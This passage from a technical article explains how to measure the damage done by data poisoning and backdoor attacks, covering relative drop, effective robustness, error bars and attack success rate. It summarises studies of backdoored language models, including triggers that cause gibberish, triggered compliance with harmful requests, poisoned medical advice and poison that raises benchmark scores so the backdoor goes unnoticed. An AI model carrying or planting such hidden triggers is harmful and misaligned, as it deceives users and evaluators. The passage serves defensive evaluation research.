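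Of the algorithms that Coalson and colleagues tested, those that train networks during the search were the least robust because they depend on the data. Training-free algorithms, which assess designs without training them, were the most robust, but their designs performed about as well as random selections. As with the spam filter that calls every message legitimate, poisoning could do little harm because the search had gained little, yet a table of R values would place these algorithms at the top.

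A search that depends less on its data can still be useful. Coalson and colleagues also found that NAS algorithms could produce designs with improved accuracy when they searched on unrelated data, such as MNIST's handwritten digits. A search can apparently learn something about good designs without the right pictures, so a developer might search on a small trusted dataset instead of a large one that an attacker could reach.

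### The trend among ordinary models

Researchers who develop defences instead want to know whether a model resists an attack better than other models that are equally accurate on clean data. For this comparison, the baseline is the accuracy an ordinary model with the same C would have after the attack.

Taori and colleagues built such a baseline into effective robustness, their measure for classifiers tested on changed inputs, not trained on poisoned data. For a model f, they write $\text{acc}_1(f)$ for accuracy on the standard test set and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ for accuracy on the changed one. The function β gives the accuracy on the changed set that is typical of ordinary models with a given standard accuracy. The measure is the difference between the actual and the typical result:

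$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

A model on the trend has an effective robustness of zero, although its accuracy may have fallen a long way.

To find β, they used 78 standard models, which had no special robustness training. They converted each accuracy x to log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), and fitted a straight line to the converted values. Log-odds spread out the accuracies near 0% and 100%, and a line fitted to them can't predict an accuracy outside that range. The fit was very close on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the standard test set, with an r² of 1.00, where 1 means that the line accounts for all the variation in the results. On a set of 2,530 video frames, r² was 0.83, probably because the categories in the videos didn't match the ones the models had learned.

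An invented trend for poisoning shows how the measure works. Suppose that a certain attack divides an ordinary model's odds of a right answer by three. A model with 90% clean accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. A model with 80% clean accuracy goes from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, or 57.1%. Two defended models, each of which loses 10 points, then compare as follows:

| Defended model | D (points) | R | Typical P for that C | Effective robustness (points) |
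|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% → 80% | 10 | 11.1% | 75.0% | +5.0 |
| 80% → 70% | 10 | 12.5% | 57.1% | +12.9 |

The two models are equal on D, and the 90% model does better on R. The 80% model does much better on effective robustness, because ordinary models that start at 80% lose far more than 10 points under this attack.

D and R can be seen as guesses about the trend. Comparing models by D is a sensible way to adjust for clean accuracy if ordinary models all lose the same number of points, while R is suitable if they all lose the same share. Fitting β measures the trend instead of guessing it.

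Their companion measure, relative robustness, compares a model f′ that has the defence with the same model f without it:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f).$$

This is a difference in percentage points. It is positive when the defence helps under attack, whereas R is positive when the attack does harm.

In the invented example, suppose that both defended models came from an ordinary model that falls from 90% to 75%. The first defence has a relative robustness of +5 points. The second has −5, even though its effective robustness was the higher of the two. The second defence lowered clean accuracy by 10 points, which lowered the typical post-attack accuracy by 17.9 points. Beating that lower figure by 12.9 points still left the model 5 points worse off. In general,

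$$\tau(f') = \big[\rho(f') - \rho(f)\big] + \big[\beta(\text{acc}_1(f')) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))\big],$$

so a defence helps under attack only if it gains more relative to the trend than it loses by moving down the trend.

The adversarially trained models that Taori and colleagues tested on the hardest video frames had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on one set of videos and +4.9 on another, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points on the same sets. Few models in the study had positive scores on both measures, and none had large scores on both.

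### Fitting a trend for poisoning

The test on photographs needed only existing models, because the researchers could run each one on both test sets. Finding a trend for poisoning requires training each model twice, once on clean data and once on poisoned data, with the same attack and poisoning rate for every model. It also requires enough ordinary models, over a wide enough range of clean accuracy, to show what is typical.

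Khan and Abusaqer's results on MNIST roughly illustrate what a trend could add. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy fell from 84.00% to 79.05% for the SVM and from 90.05% to 83.00% for logistic regression. A straight line through these two results predicts about 86% for a model with the random forest's clean accuracy of 94.75%. The forest scored 94.00%, some 8 points higher, so its lead over the other classifiers after poisoning does not seem to come only from its higher clean accuracy. But any two points lie on a line, so two models are not enough to tell whether this line describes ordinary classifiers in general.

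The trend may not be linear. Taori and colleagues also tested their models on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the standard test did hardly better than chance on these photographs, while accuracy rose steeply among the models above it, so the researchers had to fit the two parts separately. A poisoning attack designed against one network could produce a similar bend, and a single line would then give a misleading baseline for models on both sides of the bend.

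Effective robustness can also mislead when the models being compared were trained on different data. It uses accuracy on one standard test set to represent how good a model is in general, which is reasonable if all the models were trained on the same collection. A model trained on a much broader collection may do less well on that test than its general ability would suggest, because the other models were trained on pictures more like those in the test. The trend then predicts too low an accuracy for it on new photographs, so it looks robust when it is only less specialised to the standard test.

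In the photograph study, the main models above the trend at high accuracy had learned from much more data than the rest. One trained on 11,000 image categories was 2.1 points above the trend, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above. More data didn't guarantee this, since one network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was 0.23 points below the trend, while another trained on the same collection was 1.1 points above. These small differences could reflect real robustness or a mismatch between the training data and the test set, and a single standard test can't distinguish the two.

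The same difficulty would arise if an evaluator compared a classifier trained on a curated dataset with one trained on web data, using a clean test set from the curated source. Adding a clean test set from the web data would show whether the models' ranking by clean accuracy reverses. If it does, neither clean accuracy alone is a good predictor of P.

### Comparing a defence with no defence

A defended model has two possible clean baselines, its own clean accuracy and that of the model without the defence. Using its own can make a harmful defence look excellent, as these constructed results show:

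| Model | C | P | R against its own C | Loss against the undefended C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95% | 80% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Defence 1 | 82% | 79% | 3.7% | 16.8% |
| Defence 2 | 93% | 88% | 5.4% | 7.4% |

Defence 1 has the smallest R, but users would be worse off with it whether or not an attack takes place. Compared with no defence, it lowers accuracy by 13 points on clean data and by one point after poisoning. Measured from the undefended model's 95%, its loss is the largest of the three.

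The loss from that common baseline splits into the price of the defence and the damage from the attack. Write $C_0$ for the undefended model's clean accuracy, and C and P for the defended model's two accuracies:

$$C_0 - P = (C_0 - C) + (C - P).$$

With Defence 1, the model loses 16 points of accuracy, of which 13 come from the defence and 3 from the attack. With Defence 2, it loses 7 points, of which 2 come from the defence and 5 from the attack. When R is measured against the model's own clean accuracy, it counts only the loss from the attack, so a developer can lower R by shifting losses from the attack to the defence.

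Defence 2 lowers accuracy by 2 points when there is no poisoning attack and raises it by 8 points when there is one, so it raises expected accuracy if the probability of an attack exceeds 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. Defence 1 doesn't raise expected accuracy at any probability.

The defence in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* slightly reduced the attack's impact but also lowered clean accuracy. Measured against the undefended model's clean accuracy, the accuracy loss rises slightly, from 50.8% without the defence to 51.3% with it.

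One remedy is to limit how far a defence may lower clean accuracy. Many defences have an adjustable strength, such as the number of suspicious training examples to delete. At a high enough setting, a defence can remove nearly all the poison along with much of the useful data. An evaluator can require each defended model's clean accuracy to stay within, say, 5 points of the undefended model's, adjust each defence to its best setting within that limit, and then compare values of P. Defence 1 fails this requirement at the setting shown, and Defence 2 meets it.

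The cap on accuracy loss needs a stated unit and baseline. A cap of 5% of clean accuracy allows a loss of 4.75 points from a model at 95% but only 3 points from one at 60%. If the evaluator has no clean model, the only baseline may be the undefended model after poisoning. In the example, that model scores 80%. Defence 1 lowers this to 79%, so it passes a 5-point cap even though its loss from clean accuracy is far more than 5 points. Using the poisoned model as the baseline is much safer for backdoors, which often leave accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, than for indiscriminate poisoning.

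A cap also treats a defence that lowers accuracy by 4.9 points the same as one that doesn't lower it at all. Readers still need C and P for both the defended and undefended models, four accuracies in all, to weigh the defence's benefit against the accuracy it loses. They can't rely on published comparisons to be consistent about this. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found significant inconsistencies in experimental setups and evaluation metrics.

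As with architecture search, both models should receive the same training. Yang and colleagues measured a 3-point effect from training methods, which is larger than the drop in clean accuracy from Defence 2. Better training for the defended model alone could therefore hide that drop or make it look like a gain.

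## Averaging over tasks and attacks, and allowing for noise

Most evaluations test a model on several tasks, under several attacks or at several poisoning rates, and then average the results. The average relative drop depends on whether one computes the drops before or after averaging the accuracies, and any average can hide large differences between attacks. The accuracies are also uncertain because every test set is finite and retraining the same model gives a somewhat different result.

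### Averaging over tasks

An evaluator with several tasks can calculate a relative drop for each task and average them. The alternative is to average the accuracies first and calculate one relative drop from the averages. Two invented models, V and W, show that the two procedures can give opposite rankings:

| Model | Easy task | Hard task | Mean of the relative drops | Relative drop of the mean accuracy |
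|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 90% → 72% (R = 20%) | 30% → 30% (R = 0%) | 10% | 15% (60% → 51%) |
| W | 90% → 90% (R = 0%) | 30% → 21% (R = 30%) | 15% | 7.5% (60% → 55.5%) |

V looks more robust if the evaluator averages the drops, and W looks more robust if the evaluator averages the accuracies first. The relative drop of the mean accuracy is itself a weighted average of the drops on each task t, with weights proportional to clean accuracy:

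$$\frac{\sum_t (C_t - P_t)}{\sum_t C_t} = \sum_t \left(\frac{C_t}{\sum_u C_u}\right) R_t.$$

Here the easy task gets three quarters of the weight. The plain mean of the relative drops gives each task half the weight, so a point of accuracy lost on the hard task counts three times as much as one lost on the easy task.

If users send equal numbers of both kinds of question, W gives them more right answers after the attack, and averaging the accuracies first reflects this. The plain mean makes more sense if each task matters separately and the evaluator doesn't want the easy one to dominate, but it becomes unreliable when clean accuracy on any task is close to zero. Readers can calculate either figure from a table of C and P for every task.

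### Averaging over attacks

When one model is tested against several attacks on one task, averaging the relative drops gives the same result as computing the relative drop from the average accuracy, because every drop starts from the same C. But the average doesn't show how much each attack reduced accuracy.

Faruk, Reza and colleagues (2026), in *RSPDBench*, measured how much this matters for satellite and aerial images. They degraded test images from five datasets to imitate faults in real products, including a loss of resolution and a gain error that makes the whole image up to 15% too bright or too dark. They then calculated R for seven pretrained models and two models trained from scratch. The training data was clean, so the findings may not apply to poisoning.

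On four of the five datasets, the pretrained models' ranking under resolution loss was close to the reverse of their ranking under gain error. Faruk and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The median over the datasets was −0.52, which for seven models means that the rankings disagreed on 16 of the 21 pairs.

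On one dataset, the model DINOv3-Sat lost 81% of its accuracy to severe resolution loss but only 0.5% to gain error, while RAMEN lost 16% and 17.5%. The average drop is about 41% for DINOv3-Sat and 17% for RAMEN, which favours RAMEN, yet someone with sharp but badly calibrated images would do much better with DINOv3-Sat.

Averaging over models and datasets has a similar effect. The most severe gain error caused a mean drop of 4.6% and a median drop of 1.9%, but the largest drop was 29.5%. RAMEN improved on two datasets as the resolution got coarser, so some drops were negative, and such gains offset losses in an average.

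A poisoning attacker can choose the attack, so an operator has reason to give the worst result more weight than the average. An attacker who can combine several attacks may cause a larger drop than the worst single attack does. When Faruk and colleagues combined gain error, resolution loss and noise, the drop was more than 5 points larger than the drop from the worst of the three alone in 25 of 40 model-dataset pairs.

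### Curves over poisoning rates

A curve of P against the poisoning rate contains more information than any single number calculated from it. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two models that classify network traffic by consulting labelled examples supplied with each query. They flipped some of those labels, which poisons the examples the model consults rather than its training data. The accuracies are averages over five runs:

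| Model | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| TabICL | 99.1% | 99.2% | 88.2% |

Reporting only the result at 10% would make the models look almost equally robust. An average over all the rates would show some difference, but it would depend on which rates the evaluator chose. Nassiri and colleagues tested six rates above zero, four of them at 5% or below. If TabICL scored 99% at each of the five lowest rates, its average over all six would be 97.2%, which would mostly hide the fall at 20%. Weighting each rate by its probability, as in the expected-accuracy formula, at least makes the average meaningful.

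Mild attacks don't dilute the worst value, but it usually comes from the highest rate tested. If testing had stopped at 10%, TabICL's worst result would have been 99.1%. The worst value also doesn't show how much poison the attacker needed. A model that fell to 88.2% at a rate of 5% and stayed there would have the same worst value as TabICL, but an attacker would need only a quarter as much poison.

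A user with a minimum acceptable accuracy can look for the rate at which P first falls below it. If the minimum is 95%, TabICL fails at a rate between 10% and 20%, and an evaluator could narrow this down by testing rates in that range.

### Equal rates, unequal attacks

Curves from different studies all have the poisoning rate on the horizontal axis, but the same rate doesn't necessarily mean an equally strong attack. *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) kept the rate at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000, though it measured attack success rather than accuracy.

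| Attack | 5 poisoned of 500 | 500 poisoned of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Convex polytope (targeted) | 100% | 26% |
| Feature collision (targeted) | 46% | 78% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 53% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 92% |

The most successful attack on the small dataset was the least successful on the large one. The standard errors are about 7 points or less, so noise can't explain the largest changes. Each attack ran in the setting its inventors had used, so comparisons within a row are more informative than comparisons between attacks. The setting also mattered a lot. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the test with the same models and training procedure for every attack, the clean-label backdoor succeeded at most 5% of the time at every dataset size.

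Later work on language models suggests that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean data. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, every model learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a 22-fold difference.

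The number of poisoned examples isn't enough to describe an attack either. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 harmless ones to make 12 language models insert a chosen word or name when writing poems. The attack succeeded 26.0% of the time when each poisoned example contained the word or name once, and 57.7% when each contained it five times.

These results concern attack success, and accuracy may behave differently. With random label flipping, for example, the share of poisoned examples probably matters more than their number, because a larger dataset has more correct labels to offset the same number of wrong ones. But equal shares don't make accuracy losses comparable between datasets. In tests by Suya and colleagues, a 3% poisoning rate raised error by 31.9 points on the Enron emails but by 3.2 on the Adult census records. Comparing studies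 therefore requires the number of poisoned examples, the size of the training set and a description of the attack, as well as the poisoning rate.

### Error from a limited test set

A drop of 2 points on 100 test questions could easily be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If a model is right on a share p of n questions, the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side. If the clean and poisoned models each answer a separate sample of n questions, their variances add:

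$$\text{SE}(D) = \sqrt{\frac{C(1-C) + P(1-P)}{n}}.$$

With C at 92%, P at 90% and 100 questions per model, the standard error of D is 4.0 points. The interval for D is 2 ± 7.9 points, which runs from a gain of about 6 points to a loss of about 10. With 10,000 questions per model, the interval narrows to 2 ± 0.8 points.

An interval for R takes another step because R contains a ratio. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, since ln(P/C) = ln P − ln C. A small error e in P changes ln P by about e/P, so the variance of ln P is about the variance of P divided by P², or (1 − P)/(nP). The same holds for C, which gives

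$$\text{Var}\left[\ln\frac{P}{C}\right] \approx \frac{1-P}{nP} + \frac{1-C}{nC}.$$

With 100 questions per model, ln(P/C) is −0.022 with a standard error of 0.0445. Its interval runs from −0.109 to 0.065, which gives an interval for P/C from 0.897 to 1.067. Subtracting these limits from 1 gives an interval for R from −6.7% to 10.3%.

Both models usually answer the same questions, and these formulas then make the intervals too wide. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so part of the luck in choosing the questions cancels out. If the poisoned model loses b right answers and gains c, the paired formulas are

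$$\text{SE}(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}, \qquad \text{Var}\left[\ln\frac{P}{C}\right] \approx \frac{b+c}{n^2CP}.$$

The next table shows the results of both methods for a fall in accuracy from 92% to 90%. The intervals for 100 questions are rough, especially the paired one, which is based on only eight changed answers.

| Test | 95% interval for D (points) | 95% interval for R |
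|---|---|---|
| Separate samples of 100 | 2 ± 7.9 | −6.7% to 10.3% |
| Same 100 questions, 5 lost and 3 gained | 2 ± 5.5 | −4.0% to 8.0% |
| Separate samples of 10,000 | 2 ± 0.8 | 1.3% to 3.0% |
| Same 10,000 questions, 500 lost and 300 gained | 2 ± 0.6 | 1.6% to 2.8% |

If each model answered a separate sample of questions, an evaluator would need about 1,600 questions per model for the interval around a 2-point drop to exclude zero. About 800 would be enough if the models answered the same questions and the proportion of changed answers stayed the same.

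All of these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one on a reading test with several questions about each passage. A spam test set with hundreds of near-identical emails from one campaign would have the same problem. Errors of this size may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true ones 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

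### Variation between training runs

The intervals above describe two particular trained models. Training again with a different random seed, or poisoning a different random selection of examples, would change C and P even on the same questions.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between noise from the choice of questions and noise in a model's answers, which includes the effect of the training seed. Repeating a test on the same questions reveals only the noise in the answers. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and each model gives the same answers every time it is tested. Repeating the test would not change their scores, but a new set of 100 questions could easily move either score by 5 points.

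If an evaluator trains K clean and K poisoned models and tests them all on the same questions, the variance of the average drop is roughly

$$\text{Var}(\bar{D}) \approx V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{s_C^2 + s_P^2}{K},$$

where $V_{\text{questions}}$ is the variance due to the choice of questions, and $s_C$ and $s_P$ are the standard deviations between runs. More runs reduce only the second term, and more questions reduce the first.

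The results from Nassiri and colleagues contain both kinds of noise. With 20% of labels flipped, the standard deviation over five runs was 0.3 points for TabPFN-2.5 and 7.3 points for TabICL. Each run had 1,000 test rows. If the rows were new each time, sampling them would produce standard deviations of about 0.3 points for TabPFN-2.5 and 1.0 for TabICL. That would account for all of TabPFN-2.5's variation but little of TabICL's. Most of TabICL's variation must come from differences in the labelled examples or in which labels were flipped. A single run of TabICL could plausibly have given an accuracy of 81% or 95%.

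Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found even larger differences in an older study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They trained language models to follow instructions on 756 tasks, and poisoned some of the tasks so that the models would fail whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They always used 756 poisoned examples but spread them over different numbers of tasks. Their drop compares one model's scores on the same inputs with and without the trigger phrase, so it isn't D. Even an unpoisoned model lost 8.1 points on this measure.

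With 18 poisoned tasks, the average drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points across training runs. With 36, it ranged only from 42.9 to 46.0. A researcher who had trained only one model with 18 poisoned tasks could therefore have concluded either that the attack had no effect or that it did about as much damage as with 36. Spreading the same number of examples over more tasks made the attack more reliable, which an average alone would not have shown.

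### What a small drop can support

Sun and colleagues tested their 12 models on three general benchmarks before and after poisoned fine-tuning, which gives 36 pairs of accuracies. Ignoring direction, accuracy changed by 1.0 point on average. The largest rise was 3.4 points and the largest fall was 2.4. Accuracy rose in 17 of the 36 pairs in the paper's table, although the paper reports 16 slight rises. With the signs included, accuracy rose by about 0.1 points on average, so the 1.0-point average measures variation rather than damage. The paper concludes that benchmark scores drop by at most 1 point, but seven of the falls in its table are larger.

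Sampling error could explain the 3.4-point rise. It occurred on ARC-Challenge, a test of 1,172 science questions, where the interval without pairing is about ±3.9 points. HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, has about 10,000 questions and an interval of little more than ±1 point. Of the 12 changes on HellaSwag, two rises and two falls are clearly larger than that, including the 2.4-point fall.

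Even these changes can't be attributed to the poison, because Sun and colleagues compared each poisoned model with the original model before any fine-tuning, and the 1,000 harmless examples could also have changed accuracy. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a model fine-tuned on the harmless examples alone, preferably with several seeds for each version.

The results support the claim that fine-tuning with this poison left general accuracy within a few points of its starting value. They don't show that the poison caused no loss, because an interval that includes zero also includes some losses. To show that the loss is below 1 point, an evaluator needs an interval that lies entirely below 1 point. If the measured drop is zero and 8% of answers changed, that requires about 3,100 shared questions.

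More questions of the same kind would not have exposed the attack, because the fine-tuning used for the benchmark comparison taught the models to insert the year "1997" into poems. They did so in 64.5% of poems on average.

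## Attacks that leave overall accuracy intact

Post-attack accuracy and relative drop both measure a model's average behaviour on ordinary inputs. An untouched test set contains no inputs with a backdoor's trigger. Even if one test input in 1,000 carried the trigger and the model got all of those inputs wrong, accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 points. A targeted attack on one image in a test set of 10,000 lowers accuracy by only 0.01 points. A model can therefore do exactly what an attacker wants while P equals C and R is zero.

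### Attack success rate

To measure the attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoor, an evaluator adds the trigger to test inputs and counts how many get the attacker's chosen output.

In a hypothetical example, a clean image classifier labels 9,200 of 10,000 test images correctly and a backdoored one labels 9,180 correctly. The evaluator then adds the trigger to 1,000 images, none of which belong to the attacker's chosen class. The clean classifier assigns 10 of them to that class, and the backdoored classifier assigns 950.

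| Measure | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| Attack success rate on images with the trigger | 1% | 95% |

The drop of 0.2 points (R = 0.2%) is well within the sampling error for a test of this size, which would be about 0.8 points either way if the models had been tested on separate samples. On images with the trigger, the backdoored model is right at most 5% of the time. If the clean model still gets 92% of them right, R on those images is at least 94.6%. The formula for R works here, but the ordinary test set doesn't contain the inputs that the attack affects. The example is realistic, since Khan and Abusaqer found a similar contrast in their backdoored MNIST classifiers.

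Papers don't all calculate the attack success rate in the same way. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) includes every input with the trigger. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) includes only those that the backdoored model classified correctly without the trigger, to exclude unrelated errors. If the backdoored model above classified 918 of the 1,000 images correctly without the trigger, and the trigger moved 880 of those and 70 of the others into the chosen class, the first definition gives 95% and the second gives 880/918, or 95.9%. The gap can be wider for a model that makes more mistakes.

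A high ASR also needs a baseline. If the evaluator had included images that already belonged to the chosen class, even a clean model would have assigned most of them to that class. In Karlsen and Eilertsen's security-alert study, the clean Qwen3 model already misclassified most of the attacker's alerts. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) accounts for this baseline by testing the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered images and using the difference in ASR, which is 94 points in the invented example. ASR also varies between training runs, and Sun and colleagues found a median standard error of 5.1 points when they changed the random selection of data.

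Measuring ASR is difficult in practice mainly because it requires knowing the trigger or the target. Researchers who planted a backdoor know both, but someone who downloads a model doesn't. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tests an audit for language models whose poisoning affects one kind of task. When the auditors supplied the right task, the audit detected 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models, depending on the random seed. When the audit had to find the task itself, it named the right one for 53 to 56 models. The audit worked better on strong attacks, detecting 45 to 49 of the 53 models with an ASR of at least 60%. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Passing such an audit is some evidence that a model is clean, but it doesn't rule out poisoning.

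### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data and three random seeds for each setting.

The researchers measured how well the trigger phrase produced gibberish using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The experiment therefore measures attack success by how much the text degrades rather than as a percentage of inputs.

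In other experiments, they did report an ASR, such as how often a trigger made a model switch from English to German. Their "clean accuracy" was how often the model stayed in English when the trigger was absent. This is neither C nor P, because a model could answer every question wrongly in English and still score 100%.

They checked ordinary capabilities separately. For Pythia-6.9B, an existing model that they poisoned late in its training, accuracy on eight standard benchmarks changed by between −1.0 and +0.6 points. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they had fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. One version, fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all those without it. The table gives its accuracy on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, with the relative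 drops calculated from the published accuracies.

| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison | R from original | R from fine-tuning without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 95% | 50% | 75% | 21.1% | −50.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 84% | 41% | 54% | 35.7% | −31.7% |
| PIQA | 76% | 58% | 69% | 9.2% | −19.0% |

Whether the poisoned model lost or gained accuracy depends on the baseline. Here C is the accuracy of the version fine-tuned without poison, and R is negative on all three benchmarks because the poisoned model scored higher. Most of the accuracy lost relative to the original model seems to come from the fine-tuning itself. Souly and colleagues note that the fine-tuning data had no multiple-choice questions, so the models often had trouble answering with a letter. They suggest that the poisoned version kept more of its abilities because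 its training data was more varied.

With 100 questions per benchmark, the margin of error for the difference between the two fine-tuned models is about 13 points, treating the samples as independent. Only the 25-point gain on ARC-Easy is clearly larger, and it comes from one pair of models. There is no sign that the poison reduced accuracy, but the results don't support the paper's statement that the two fine-tuned models performed similarly. The models also differed in how often they refused harmless requests that sounded harmful, which accuracy doesn't measure. The original model refused 6% of these requests, compared with 29% for the model fine-tuned without poison and 39% for the one fine-tuned with it.

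Later work qualifies the claim that the number of poisoned examples determines whether an attack succeeds. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), models learned to answer someone called Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate of German answers in each run stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples. With only 500, adding clean data lowered the rate. A fixed number of poisoned examples may therefore work regardless of the amount of clean data only if it is above some minimum. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed.

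Backdoors don't always survive later training. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated the one in Pythia by training the model on examples of the desired behaviour. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), one backdoor design survived several stages of clean training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, with poison making up 0.1% of the pretraining data. The poisoned models' scores stayed close to the unpoisoned model's on every pretraining benchmark. Scores on one of these, WinoGrande, could hardly have fallen because they were already close to chance.

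### Poisoned models with better scores

A poisoned model can even score higher than the model it replaces. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned data that also raises benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use it. They fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, for MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), TweetEval (classifying the sentiment of tweets) and FalseReject (answering harmless requests about sensitive topics instead of refusing them).

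Scores rose in all 30 combinations of model, task and attack scenario, and the ASR on held-out inputs ranged from 82.33% to 100%. In 24 of the combinations the attacker also controlled the benchmark's test set, so those scores aren't P. The other six used an unmodified benchmark:

| Task and model | Score before | Score after | Gain (points) | Relative drop | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen | 61.32% | 63.60% | 2.28 | −3.7% | 95.80% |
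| MMLU, Gemma | 55.48% | 59.08% | 3.60 | −6.5% | 100% |
| TweetEval, Qwen | 56.48% | 73.84% | 17.36 | −30.7% | 99.67% |
| TweetEval, Gemma | 52.04% | 72.60% | 20.56 | −39.5% | 100% |
| FalseReject, Qwen | 53.04% | 90.30% | 37.26 | −70.2% | 91.67% |
| FalseReject, Gemma | 50.17% | 86.59% | 36.42 | −72.6% | 99.67% |

The negative relative drops are not evidence that these models withstood the attack or benefited from it, because the "before" score is not C. For MMLU and TweetEval, it comes from the model before any fine-tuning, and for FalseReject it comes from a model fine-tuned on general data alone. Neither score shows what accuracy the same task data would have produced without the poison. If clean data would have raised Qwen to 75% on TweetEval, for example, the poison lowered its accuracy by 1.16 points and R is 1.5%.

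When Wu and colleagues increased the poisoning rate for Qwen, the gains on the unmodified benchmarks shrank for all three tasks. The useful examples in the data probably caused the gains, and the poison reduced them. The team trained each configuration only once, so the smaller gains on MMLU are less certain than the larger ones.

In a further experiment with a different training method, based on preferences between answers, they report attack success before and after poisoning. In one model, attack success rose from 1% to 30% and the helpfulness score from 39.4% to 40.4%. In another, attack success rose from 1% to 7% and the helpfulness score from 58.2% to 76.5%. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) likewise found that attack success and benchmark scores both rose as a model trained on poisoned examples of reasoning.

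In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared clean and poisoned versions of the same fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4o to give three kinds of medical advice and tested it on patient notes and on three sets of medical questions. Each cell gives the clean version's result, then the poisoned version's.

| Advice poisoned | Effect on advice | MedQA accuracy | MedMCQA accuracy | PubMedQA accuracy |
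|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Recommended a vaccine: 99.50% → 20.40% | 81.93% → 78.87% | 73.58% → 69.88% | 64.30% → 62.30% |
| Drugs | Suggested a harmful combination: 0.50% → 60.20% | 80.83% → 80.20% | 73.06% → 71.72% | 67.70% → 61.20% |
| Diagnostic tests | Recommended an MRI scan: 45.50% → 97.01% | 80.20% → 81.46% | 72.36% → 72.70% | 61.60% → 64.30% |

The model with poisoned advice on diagnostic tests became more accurate on all three benchmarks. The other two models lost some accuracy. The 3.7-point fall on MedMCQA and the 6.5-point fall on PubMedQA are both more than three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to the sampling of questions. But the largest relative drop in accuracy in the table is 9.6%, and nobody could infer from that figure that the model had begun to suggest dangerous drug combinations. Testing the advice itself reveals the attack immediately.

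### Deferred poisoning

Some poisoned models handle ordinary inputs well but fail when those inputs change slightly. *Deferred Poisoning*, a paper by He, Tian and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI, describes an attack that produces such models. The poisoned model's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is, stays low on the training images but rises steeply for images that differ a little from them. Training and validation accuracy are similar, so the usual warning sign of a large gap between them is missing.

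The drop in accuracy varied by dataset. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the poisoned models were within 1 percentage point of the clean ones, and a ResNet18 network scored 72% whether clean or poisoned. But on CIFAR-10, a VGG16 network fell from 89% to 75%, a relative drop (R) of 15.7%. Someone who knew the clean accuracy would notice this, but a victim who had trained only on the poisoned data might not.

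Accuracy on slightly disturbed images reveals the problem. He and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. The relative drops in the next table give the accuracy each model loses to noise as a share of its accuracy on ordinary images.

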